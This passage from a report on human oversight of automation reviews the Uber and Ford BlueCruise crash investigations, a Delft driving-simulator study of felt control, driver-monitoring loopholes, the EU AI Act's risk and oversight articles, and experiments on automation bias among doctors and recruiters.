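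Uber also limited operators to four hours a shift in the driver's seat, with a break after two. Two hours is still four times Bainbridge's half hour, so the new camera system probably does more to keep operators attentive. When an operator looks away for several seconds, it sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor.

In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is weak evidence about future crashes, because the engineers already knew what had gone wrong in this one. Uber also reported no rise in false alarms after it removed the one-second wait, but only at speeds up to 25 mph.

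In November 2019 the NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to require a safety report from every company that tests automated cars on public roads. It also asked the regulator to judge whether each company's safeguards, including its monitoring of operators, were adequate. Such reports were voluntary at the time. Only 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California.

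The NTSB asked Uber to finish its formal safety management system, which the company expected to take until 2024. It also asked Arizona to require companies to apply before testing, to require each application to include a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and to have experts review the applications. It wanted other states to be told about the crash and adopt the same requirements. When the board made these recommendations, 20 months after Herzberg's death, other companies could still test in Arizona with a single operator and without applying for a permit.

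## Driver assistance: measuring whether drivers have meaningful control

Many drivers of ordinary cars now have much the same task as the operator of Uber's test car. Their cars steer, accelerate and brake by themselves, but the drivers must watch the road constantly and take over when the system fails. SAE International, an engineering standards body, calls this Level 2, or partial driving automation.

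In Tempe, investigators worked out who had controlled the car only after it had killed someone. Carmakers and regulators need a way to measure control earlier. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tried to do this in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. They compared how much control drivers said they felt they had with what the drivers did at the steering wheel.

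### Eight drives, eight failures

The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, were students and researchers at the university. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back. The simulated car travelled along a two-lane country road at a fixed 50 km/h, and the driver had no pedals. The traffic ahead moved at 40 km/h, so the car repeatedly had to move into the oncoming lane to overtake.

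After some practice, each participant drove once by hand and then eight times with automation, for about 103 seconds each time. At some point in every automated drive, the software steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had not detected the rider. The car would hit the motorcycle unless the driver intervened. The motorcycle's place in the traffic changed between drives so that participants could not learn where to expect it.

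Each participant completed four drives with each of two ways of dividing the steering. In *shared control*, the driver and the automation push on the wheel at the same time, and the car follows the combined effect. In *traded control*, only one of them steers at a time. The automation lets go once the driver applies a torque of more than 0.2 newton-metres (N·m), about the weight of a 100-gram chocolate bar at the rim of the wheel. It starts to take the wheel back once the driver's torque has stayed below that level for a second.

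### From properties to questions

George and colleagues based their questions on the four properties of meaningful human control that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed. They left out the first, a morally bounded domain of use, because both ways of steering had the same domain. For the other three, they wrote five statements, which participants rated from 1 to 10 after each automated drive. They also predicted how each rating would relate to measurements from the simulator.

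| Statement, shortened | Property | Predicted link | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control | Ability and authority | Lower with slow reactions, hard or frequent steering, jerky driving and a short time to collision | *Higher* with slow reactions; no clear link with the rest |
| The car understood my intentions | Compatible representations | Lower with steering conflict and takeovers | Lower with conflict; no clear link with takeovers |
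| I understood the car | Compatible representations | Lower with conflict and frequent steering | No clear link |
| We worked towards the same goal | Compatible representations | Lower with conflict, takeovers, and hard or frequent steering | No clear link |
| I felt responsible | Links to aware people | Higher with takeovers and with distance from the automation's planned path | No clear link |

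Two more statements, on safety and trust, did not belong to any property.

Reaction time runs from the moment the automation begins its faulty manoeuvre to the driver's first detectable response. Steering conflict measures how hard the driver and the automation push against each other:

*conflict* = −(*driver's torque* × *automation's torque*)

If the driver pushes left with 1 N·m (counted as +1) while the automation pushes right with 0.5 N·m (−0.5), the conflict is 0.5. If both push the same way, there is no conflict. The measure also excludes torques below 0.2 N·m.

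Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed course or speed. In the simplest case, it is the gap between them divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 7 metres behind a motorcycle and travelling 10 km/h faster would hit it in about 2.5 seconds. George and colleagues used a version that also accounts for sideways movement, and recorded the lowest value during each failure.

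### What the drivers did and felt

Drivers reacted faster with shared control, by 1.33 standard deviations, a large difference. They also used less peak force, took over more often and kept a longer time to collision. George and colleagues had predicted all four differences. They had also expected shared control to reduce steering conflict and make driving smoother, but found no evidence of either.

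Two of the four differences may come partly from how the researchers measured them. Under shared control, a driver's response or takeover began as soon as the two torques conflicted, but under traded control it began only when the driver's push disengaged the automation. A driver who simply held the wheel firmly could therefore register a quick response under shared control. Time to collision is a fairer test because it had the same definition in both modes. On that measure, the advantage of shared control was smaller, at 0.35 standard deviations. A difference at least that large would arise about 3% of the time if the modes were equally safe.

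The ratings matched the measurements much less well. George and colleagues predicted 15 links and confirmed one: the more the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. One other link was statistically significant, but it was the opposite of what they had predicted, with drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure feeling more in control.

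If none of the links were real and the tests were independent, fifteen tests at the usual 5% threshold would still have a 54% chance of producing at least one significant result. A strict correction for multiple tests lowers the threshold to about 0.3%. The finding on steering conflict would meet it (*p* = 0.001), but the finding on reaction time would not (*p* = 0.014), so that finding needs to be tested again with more drivers.

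If the finding is real, complacency might explain it, since people who feel in control may pay less attention. George and colleagues doubt this because shared control brought both faster reactions and higher ratings for control. But their statistical model already accounts for the difference between the modes, so complacency could still explain the pattern among drives in the same mode. George and colleagues also suggest that a driver who reacts late has to make a bigger correction, which may make the driver feel more in control.

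### Why felt control is weak evidence of safety

Suppose that drivers of car A rate their control at 8 out of 10 and take 1.5 seconds to react to a failure, while drivers of car B rate theirs at 6 and take 1 second. At 50 km/h, car A travels about 7 metres farther than car B before its driver reacts. A regulator who saw only the ratings would prefer car A. These figures are invented, but they match the direction of the Delft result.

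Carmakers could also raise such ratings without making a car safer. The automation in the simulator followed a prerecorded path and never adapted to the driver, yet participants still felt understood when it resisted them less. George and colleagues conclude that careful tuning may be enough to create this feeling. The feeling is therefore a poor test of whether a car responds to its driver's reasons.

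Feelings of responsibility have a similar weakness. Participants rated their responsibility highly in both modes, but the researchers had told them beforehand that they had to intervene. People will apparently accept responsibility assigned to them whether or not the design lets them act on it. A driver who gives a high rating could therefore still become one of Elish's moral crumple zones, blamed for a crash they had little power to prevent.

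Ratings and comments are more useful for finding faults in a design. Participants complained of forces that worked against their intentions, abrupt takeovers, and returns to the lane that came too early. One said they felt less responsible when shared control seemed to force them into a move. Drivers may give up on an override that takes too much effort, so a carmaker should look into such complaints even if reaction times are good.

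### What the simulator left out

George and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration of a method and do not claim that its results apply to drivers in general. The participants were young, mostly academic, and in no danger. They couldn't brake, which is what many drivers would do first. The automation also lacked the warning sounds and takeover requests that a real car might have. The experiment measured each property with only a few questions, and none of them tested whether an investigator could trace the car's actions back to the people responsible.

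The most serious gap concerns attention, because the experiment measured how people handle a failure they expect. The researchers warned participants that the automation might cause a collision, and it then failed in every drive, less than two minutes after the start. In Tempe, by contrast, the failure came on a route that Vasquez had driven many times before. The results are therefore weak evidence of how people would handle the first failure in a year. A longer study could include many drives without a failure, but participants would have to spend days in the simulator to provide enough data.

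The study also looked only at drivers, so a car that never resisted its driver might score very well in the simulator and still let that driver speed past a school. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) extends meaningful human control to the whole traffic system. A car should also respond to the reasons of carmakers, regulators and other road users.

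### Interviews with Tesla users

Researchers can interview people who have used automation on real roads for months. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, drew on interviews with 103 Tesla users. Despite its name, Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) is a Level 2 system that needs constant supervision. An earlier analysis by much the same team, *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (2024), compared how safe drivers felt with how well FSD Beta, a test version, followed their reasons. Drivers tended to feel safer and trust the system more when it drove as they wanted, for example by making safe manoeuvres, but there were notable exceptions.

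This supports the idea that drivers notice whether a car tracks their reasons. But George and colleagues warn that drivers who trust the car more may take over later. A car that nearly always follows its driver's wishes may therefore do better on tracking and still leave the driver less able to intervene when it fails.

The interviews have two weaknesses as a measure of control. George and colleagues point out that the questions were not designed to measure it, so researchers had to infer it from answers about other things. The drivers may also be unusual. For a related study at Delft, *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), researchers recruited Tesla users through Reddit, YouTube, Tesla Motors Club and similar online communities. People who discuss their cars online probably know more about the software than the average owner, and may be more loyal to it.

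### Evaluating control after a crash

Crashes show how drivers behave when they are not expecting a test. In *Gaps in the Control of Automated Vehicles on Roads*, Calvert, van Arem and colleagues (2020) used crashes to evaluate human control over partially automated cars. According to George and colleagues' summary of that work, drivers often did not understand how well the system or they themselves could react, and manufacturers used disclaimers to distance themselves from responsibility.

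Two crashes in 2024 involved Ford Mustang Mach-E cars with BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. On 24 February in San Antonio, Texas, one of the Fords hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph and killed the Honda's driver. On 3 March in Philadelphia, another hit a stationary car at about 72 mph and pushed it into a second one, killing the drivers of those two cars. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), neither the Fords nor their drivers braked or swerved before impact. Many of the NTSB's findings are relevant to the four properties, though the NTSB doesn't use them.

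| Property | Findings about the Ford crashes |
|---|---|
| A morally bounded domain of use | Hands-free mode worked only on approved highways, but it also allowed 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit |
| Compatible representations | Above 65 mph, the cruise control did not slow down for stationary vehicles; the owner's manual did not say so |
| Ability and authority | Both drivers could have braked or steered at any time, but one was looking at a screen, and the other was drunk and probably using a phone |
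| Links to aware people | Ford learned of the first crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later, and of the second from the NTSB about a month later |

In each case, the driver ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stationary vehicle moments before, although the driver in Philadelphia then lost control and hit a barrier. An attentive driver therefore had some chance of avoiding the collision, but it would not have been easy. Ford emphasised that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). That finding is compatible with poor human control, because the problem lay in what Ford had designed the equipment to do.

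An evaluation after a crash is limited by the available records. In San Antonio, Ford's BlueCruise module failed to record the crash. In Philadelphia, it stored only two seconds of data from before the impact. Without Ford's help, the NTSB could not even have established that BlueCruise was on.

Early reports of crashes can also mislead. In June 2026 a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) described the car as using an automated driving feature. The NTSB later found that the driver had overridden the automation by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. The danger came from the driver's full authority over the car's speed.

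### Whether driver monitoring keeps drivers attentive

BlueCruise had the kind of protection that Uber added only after Herzberg's death. A camera on the steering column follows the driver's eyes and head, and the system gives an alert when the driver has looked away from the road for five seconds without a break. The camera data from San Antonio show how a driver can stay within this limit and still see very little. In the last five seconds, the driver's gaze moved as follows:

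- the centre screen for 1.4 seconds, then the road for 0.4;
- the screen for 1.6 seconds, then the road for 0.4;
- the screen for 1 second, then the road for 0.2.

The driver looked at the road for one second in total while the car travelled about 167 metres. Each glance, however short, restarted the five-second count.

Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, has a stricter test. To score well, a system has to warn drivers when they look away for three seconds at a time, and also when they look away for a total of ten seconds in any half minute. Only a two-second look at the road restarts the count. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, so such a system would probably have given him another warning. It is less certain that the warning would have saved anyone, because he had already received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the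 crash and had gone back to the screen after both.

In the Philadelphia case, the monitoring software recorded that the driver was facing the windscreen throughout the last five seconds. To see whether she could have been looking at a phone, NTSB investigators had a test driver hold one at the top of the steering wheel in the same model. When he looked at the phone, the system recorded that he was looking at the windscreen. Ford had also not designed the system to recognise drowsiness or impairment, so it could not detect that a driver was drunk.

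Steering-wheel sensors are even easier to satisfy. In a fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, that the NTSB investigated earlier, the automation had been on for 37 minutes, and the sensor had detected the driver's hands for 25 seconds of that time. A 2025 study cited by the NTSB found that drivers of cars with such sensors took their hands off the wheel long enough to get a warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about once every three minutes at 60 mph. This rate measures how often drivers stop following the manual's instructions, but not whether the warnings make them safer.

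Designers can also give drivers a reason to stay involved, rather than rely on a camera to catch them when they stop. The NTSB cites 2024 research in which drivers paid more attention when they shared the steering with a system that kept less precisely to the middle of the lane. This is consistent with the faster reactions to shared control in Delft. But shared steering helps only if drivers hold the wheel, and hands-free systems are designed so that they do not have to. BlueCruise let drivers make small steering corrections without switching it off, but the San Antonio driver was not touching the wheel, and the Philadelphia driver seemed to be resting her forearms on it.

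### Limits on roads and speeds

Ford allowed hands-free driving only on Blue Zones, its name for mapped highways with separate entrances and exits. The NTSB approves of this limit because the car enforces it, and has for years asked other carmakers to build in similar limits. The limit worked as Ford intended in 2024, but it could not have prevented the two crashes because both happened on approved roads.

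The domain was also too wide in the speeds it allowed. Hands-free BlueCruise worked at up to 80 mph, but Ford had programmed the cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph. Like Uber's engineers, Ford's were worried that the car would mistake signs or bridges for stopped vehicles and brake for no reason. Automatic emergency braking remained on, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems to recognise a stationary car at high speed in the dark. Between 65 and 80 mph at night, the driver was therefore the only dependable safeguard against hitting a stopped car, even though hands-free driving made it easy to relax.

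A lower top speed would have reduced that hazard whether or not the driver was paying attention. At 45 mph, the limit in the Philadelphia work zone, a car has 39% of the kinetic energy it has at 72 mph. The NTSB also thinks the Ford's collision warning and emergency braking would have been more likely to help at that speed. Ford offered a cruise control that follows speed limits, but drivers could leave it off or set it to go 20 mph over the limit, which would have allowed the car to enter the work zone at 65 mph.

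Some limits depend on the weather as well as the road, so the car has to detect when visibility is too poor. FSD relies on cameras and has software that should warn drivers about fog, dust or sun glare. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, opened an investigation in October 2024 after a Tesla with FSD on killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis that covers more than 3.2 million vehicles. CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that the agency sees evidence that the software can fail to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, this step means that NHTSA considers the problem potentially real and significant but has not yet concluded that the cars have a defect.

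### Whether these safeguards reduce crashes

Numerous studies that the NTSB cites found that drivers do other things more often when using Level 2 automation than when driving by hand. One of them, from 2025, found that drivers did so considerably more with a carmaker's later system, which could steer for longer, than with its earlier one. Design and marketing may matter too, because in a survey of owners, the share comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the manufacturer.

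These studies measure glances, habits and opinions, not crashes, and American crash reports are too incomplete to supply the missing data. Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on during the last 30 seconds. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, and Ford had reported 35. But Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, which accounts for 83% of its reports, while Ford had not designed its data link to detect such crashes. The NTSB concludes that many such crashes are probably missing from the database.

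Even complete crash counts would not allow a fair comparison without the distance driven. If one system has 10 crashes in 10 million miles and another has 40 in 80 million, the second has four times as many crashes but half the rate. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to make carmakers report the miles driven with automation on. The NTSB closed that recommendation in 2026 as not acceptably met. A fair comparison would also have to account for road type, since hands-free systems mostly run on highways, where there are no crossings or pedestrians.

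European cars may offer a better test. The European Union (EU) has required systems that warn distracted drivers in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. Researchers could compare the crash records of similar cars built just before and just after manufacturers added the warnings. But this would show the warnings' effect across all driving, not just when automation is on.

### American and international rules

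When the NTSB published its report in March 2026, the United States had no federal performance standard for driver monitoring, no requirement to record whether a Level 2 system was on, and no guidelines for how such systems should work. The Department of Transportation had planned to propose wider recording rules but dropped the plan in 2025. A new federal standard for emergency braking does cover stationary vehicles like the ones the two Fords hit.

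The NTSB asked NHTSA to require monitoring that adds up short glances and can distinguish a phone from the road. It also asked for crash recording and automatic reports to manufacturers. It asked Ford for better monitoring, emergency braking that drivers cannot switch off while BlueCruise is on, and tighter limits on speeding. Neither NHTSA nor Ford has to follow these recommendations. Shepardson reported that board member Thomas Chapman accused NHTSA of a "lack of leadership" at the hearing.

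NHTSA can act against a particular system if it finds a safety defect. In October 2025 it opened a second investigation into FSD, covering 2.88 million cars, after 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights. According to Xinhua, the reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Such an investigation can lead to a recall, but only after cars with the suspected defect have been on the road for some time.

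Under the United Nations (UN) system, authorities check a type of car before it goes on sale. UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision, and requires them to monitor whether the driver is still engaged. The EU, Japan and others apply UN vehicle regulations. The United States does not, and lets manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards. Approval in advance gives regulators a chance to find a weakness such as the phone on the steering wheel before anyone is hurt, if their tests include it.

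## High-risk AI in the European Union: design first, then human oversight

European law also requires tests before sale for some AI systems whose main danger is an unfair decision. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its special requirements for "high-risk" systems do not apply yet. These systems include many used in hiring, education, credit scoring, medicine and public administration. The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. For a hiring tool, the provider is the software company that sells it and the deployer is the employer that buys it.

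### Article 9: reducing risk by design

Article 9 requires a process of risk management that lasts as long as the system does. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It estimates how large they are in normal use and in foreseeable misuse, adds what it learns after the sale, and chooses measures against them. The amended wording, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, puts these measures in much the same order as ISO 12100:

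1. design and development that eliminate or reduce the risk "in as far as technically feasible";
2. where appropriate, mitigation and control measures for risks that the provider cannot eliminate;
3. information for the deployer and, where appropriate, training.

The Act covers a wider range of risks than the machine standard because it refers to fundamental rights. A tool that wrongly rejects a job applicant causes no physical injury, but its provider must still treat unlawful discrimination as a risk.

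The duty to design has limits. Earlier in the negotiations, lawmakers wanted providers to reduce risks as far as possible, but the final Act requires less. A provider may stop once the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, is "judged to be acceptable". The article sets no numerical threshold and doesn't specify who decides, so in practice the provider decides first. The duty also covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. If an employer gives one recruiter 2,000 applications a week, for example, the provider can do little about it. Dobbe's objection that safety belongs to the whole system therefore applies here too, and the Act addresses it only partly, through separate duties for deployers.

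Before putting a system on the market, providers must test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand. Otherwise a company could look at the results and then choose a threshold that its product passes.

### Article 14: what overseers must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight is aimed particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must enable its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

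- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it at all;
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

The provider can build measures for human oversight into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's own duties. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system appears to present a risk, the deployer must suspend it and notify the provider and the authorities. The deployer must also tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them.

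Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask that ability, authority and responsibility match, and the two articles together cover much of this. But neither mentions time, which McDermid puts first among the conditions for an override. Even with full authority, a recruiter who has only 20 seconds per application has little control over the outcome.

The AI Act's rule on automation bias is weaker than it looks. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, and they call the division of responsibility between providers and deployers asymmetric. A provider could arguably comply by putting a warning in the training material. The deployer sets the workload and the targets, which probably affect the bias more, but no article requires it to measure how often its staff accept wrong output.

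### A tool that ranks job applicants

Annex III of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates among its high-risk uses. The European Commission gives the example of an employment agency whose caseworkers use a system that ranks candidates, and who may rely on it heavily because they have so many applications. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a human in the loop does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category.

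*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives the example of a hiring tool. Applicants record answers to interview questions, software transcribes them, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants scores each person's fit from 0 to 100. The main risk is that the model scores some people below their real suitability. Suppose a company sells a version that also ranks the applicants, and finds in testing that people who have taken a career break get lower scores because recruiters rarely hired such people in the past.

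Under Article 9, the company would start with the design. It could train the model on how well people did in the job rather than on whom recruiters chose, although it has performance records only for those it hired. If the model is readable, the company could set the penalty for a career break to zero, as the researchers could with asthma in the pneumonia model. It would then have to check that other inputs, such as the date of the last job, do not bring the penalty back. It could also drop the video and use only the transcript, so that the model cannot learn from applicants' faces or living rooms.

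For the second step, the company might add a control that withholds a ranking if people with career breaks reach the shortlist less than 80% as often as other applicants. For the third, it would tell employers that it has tested the tool only for office jobs. The Act prescribes none of these particular measures, and the 80% figure is invented.

The table applies Article 14 to the same tool.

| The recruiter must be able to | The provider could build | The employer could add |
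|---|---|---|
| Understand limits and notice faults | Test results by type of job; an alert for unusual applications | Recruiters who know the job |
| Stay aware of automation bias | A screen that hides the score until the recruiter has given one | A limit on applications per hour |
| Interpret the score | The answers that raised or lowered it; a note that 80 is not an 80% chance of success | Training with real examples |
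| Override the ranking | A control that moves an applicant up or down | Authority to use it without a manager's approval |
| Stop the tool safely | A stop button that also holds back every rejection letter | Enough staff to continue by hand |

The last row shows what a safe state can mean for software. A hiring tool stops safely if it returns all applications to a recruiter, but not if it stops halfway through sending rejections.

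A ranking also hides its own mistakes. Recruiters usually start at the top, so they may never open the application of a suitable person whom the tool has put near the bottom. Reading 1,000 applications at five minutes each would take 83 hours and would remove most of the reason for buying the tool. The employer could instead have a recruiter read a random sample of *n* low-ranked applications. The chance of finding at least one mistake is about:

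*P* = 1 − (1 − *ed*)^*n*

Here *e* is the share of low-ranked applicants who deserved a higher rank, and *d* is the chance that the recruiter recognises such a case. If *e* is 5% and she recognises every case, reviewing a sample of 60 takes five hours and gives her a 95% chance of finding at least one. If she recognises only 60% of them, the chance falls to 84%. Out of 900 low-ranked applicants, 45 deserved a higher rank, and the sample would contain about three of them. Reviewing a sample can therefore reveal that the tool is faulty, but it helps hardly any of the people affected, which is a strong reason to correct the design first.

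### When the rules apply

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include hiring, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the same dates for the duty of human oversight. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that the amendments clarify a grace period for systems already on the market. Nobody can yet compare harm before and after the Act, so evidence on its approach to oversight has to come from experiments.

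### The draft standard on oversight

Article 14 leaves most of the detail to technical standards, which the European Commission has asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write. The Commission's *General FAQ* includes human oversight among the subjects. As with the robot standards, providers that follow a listed standard will be presumed to comply.

The oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. It came out on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). A companion draft on risk management opened for comment in May, according to CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). ISO/IEC's international guide, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for comment until February.

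To speed up work on AI standards, CEN and CENELEC allowed them to skip the usual formal vote if the result of the public enquiry is positive (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Comments from the enquiry then go into the next version. If the oversight standard takes this route, providers may have to work with a first edition that still has known weaknesses.

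DIN's published contents list suggests that the draft is more specific than the Act. It has headings for the time available to react, overloaded overseers and testing for automation bias. It treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions. Oversight can be continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, or review afterwards, and a clause covers cases where nobody could intervene in real time. Another heading concerns limits on the residual risk that a provider may leave to the deployer's measures. If the final text sets a strict limit, a provider could no longer keep a dangerous design and rely on a recruiter to catch its mistakes.

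### Doctors with right and wrong advice

All of this assumes that overseers can recognise wrong output. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in medicine, where experts can agree on the right answer beforehand.

A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had each completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases; the other half had error-free recommendations. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

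Physicians with error-free advice chose the right main diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those whose advice was partly wrong. After statistical adjustment the difference was 18.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 26.6. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the second group's accuracy on the other three cases must have been about 62%:

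(90.5 + *x*)/2 = 76.1, so *x* = 61.7

On that estimate, the physicians still got most of the flawed cases right, but they made about four times as many mistakes as their colleagues. This is discouraging for Article 14's approach to automation bias, since a 20-hour course is more training than many overseers will get. But the trial was small and had no group that worked without AI, so it does not show whether partly wrong advice is worse than none.

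Other studies did include that comparison. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises one with 223 healthcare professionals, in which incorrect recommendations pushed accuracy below its level without AI, while correct ones raised it considerably. McKnight's Senior Living describes another, in which clinicians diagnosed 73% of cases correctly on their own. A standard model raised that figure by 2.9 percentage points, and a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3. When explanations accompanied the biased model's predictions, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement. This weakens the case for relying on explanations to help overseers interpret output, as did the apartment-price experiments with visible formulas.

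An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows how much experience helps. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists in the experiment rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
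|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group of radiologists followed wrong suggestions more than half the time. In the same session, when the suggestion was right, the radiologists still gave a different rating about one time in five (middle column).

Both kinds of mistake count towards the result. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and the overseer's accuracy is *p* with right advice and *q* with wrong advice, their combined accuracy is:

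*accuracy* = *ap* + (1 − *a*)*q*

The suggestions were right in 28 of the 40 later cases, or 70%. At the rates in the table, inexperienced readers would have rated 62% of such a set correctly, which is worse than copying every suggestion. Very experienced readers would have reached 71%, about the same as copying. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the formula gives 80% for very experienced readers, so supervision would lower accuracy by 15 percentage points. The calculation shows why an overseer can make a good system worse, although the radiologists might well have trusted such an AI more, which would change *p* and *q*.

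Medical Economics reports research in which adding a human checker significantly lowered performance when the AI alone was better than people. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. One explanation is algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. This tendency seems strongest among highly trained experts.

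The people who gain most from AI may also be the most exposed to its errors. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that suggestions from a language model improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Much of this improvement disappeared when the suggestions were biased.

These experiments probably exaggerate the problem in daily practice, because researchers made the advice wrong in 30% or 50% of cases and no patient was at risk. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real consultations, a classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had received the chatbot's assessment from the notes of those who had not, so the physicians evidently were not copying it wholesale. But a physician can write independent notes on most patients and still miss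 the one serious error, which comparing notes might not reveal. Research on people monitoring reliable machines suggests that rare errors may be harder to catch than frequent ones.

### Recruiters and public officials

There is less evidence from hiring, but it is more favourable. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared the gender fairness of candidate selection with and without AI recommendations, using a ratio where higher is fairer. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. After recruiters chose among them, the score rose to 0.791, close to the 0.813 of recruiters who searched by hand without recommendations. The fairest selections came from recruiters who first looked through the recommendations and then searched for more candidates themselves.

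Here human oversight did reduce a bias in the output. One possible reason is that the recruiters could look for people the AI had left out, rather than only approve or reject a list. But recruiters who skip recommendations may differ from those who use them, or may be filling different kinds of jobs. The ratio also doesn't measure how good the selected candidates were.

A radiologist can learn from a biopsy whether a rating was right, but an employer never finds out how the people it rejected would have done. Laux and Ruschemeier use fairness in hiring to illustrate how hard it is to establish that an overseer was biased when nobody knows the true outcome. Recruiters may also defer to AI more than doctors do, because people rely on it more when its output is harder to verify.

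The results are less encouraging in public decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model's score did not make people's decisions more accurate and, in some conditions, widened the racial disparity in them. The participants anchored on the score. The same book cites Stevenson's 2018 study of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their old habits. Testing overseers in the first month may therefore be a poor guide to how they behave after a year.

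### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, used such findings to argue against the rules themselves. His 2022 paper, "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms", starts from evidence that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. If so, having an overseer makes a faulty algorithm easier to adopt without correcting it. A public agency can answer its critics by saying that a person always makes the final decision. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. Green fears that the rules create a false sense of security and so let in systems that people would otherwise have refused.

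He does not propose removing people from decisions. He wants the agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public should be able to review that justification before the agency may go ahead.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that adding a human does not in itself ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability. An EDPS checklist (2026) describes oversight as active involvement, in which people assess the output and override, suspend or disregard it where necessary.

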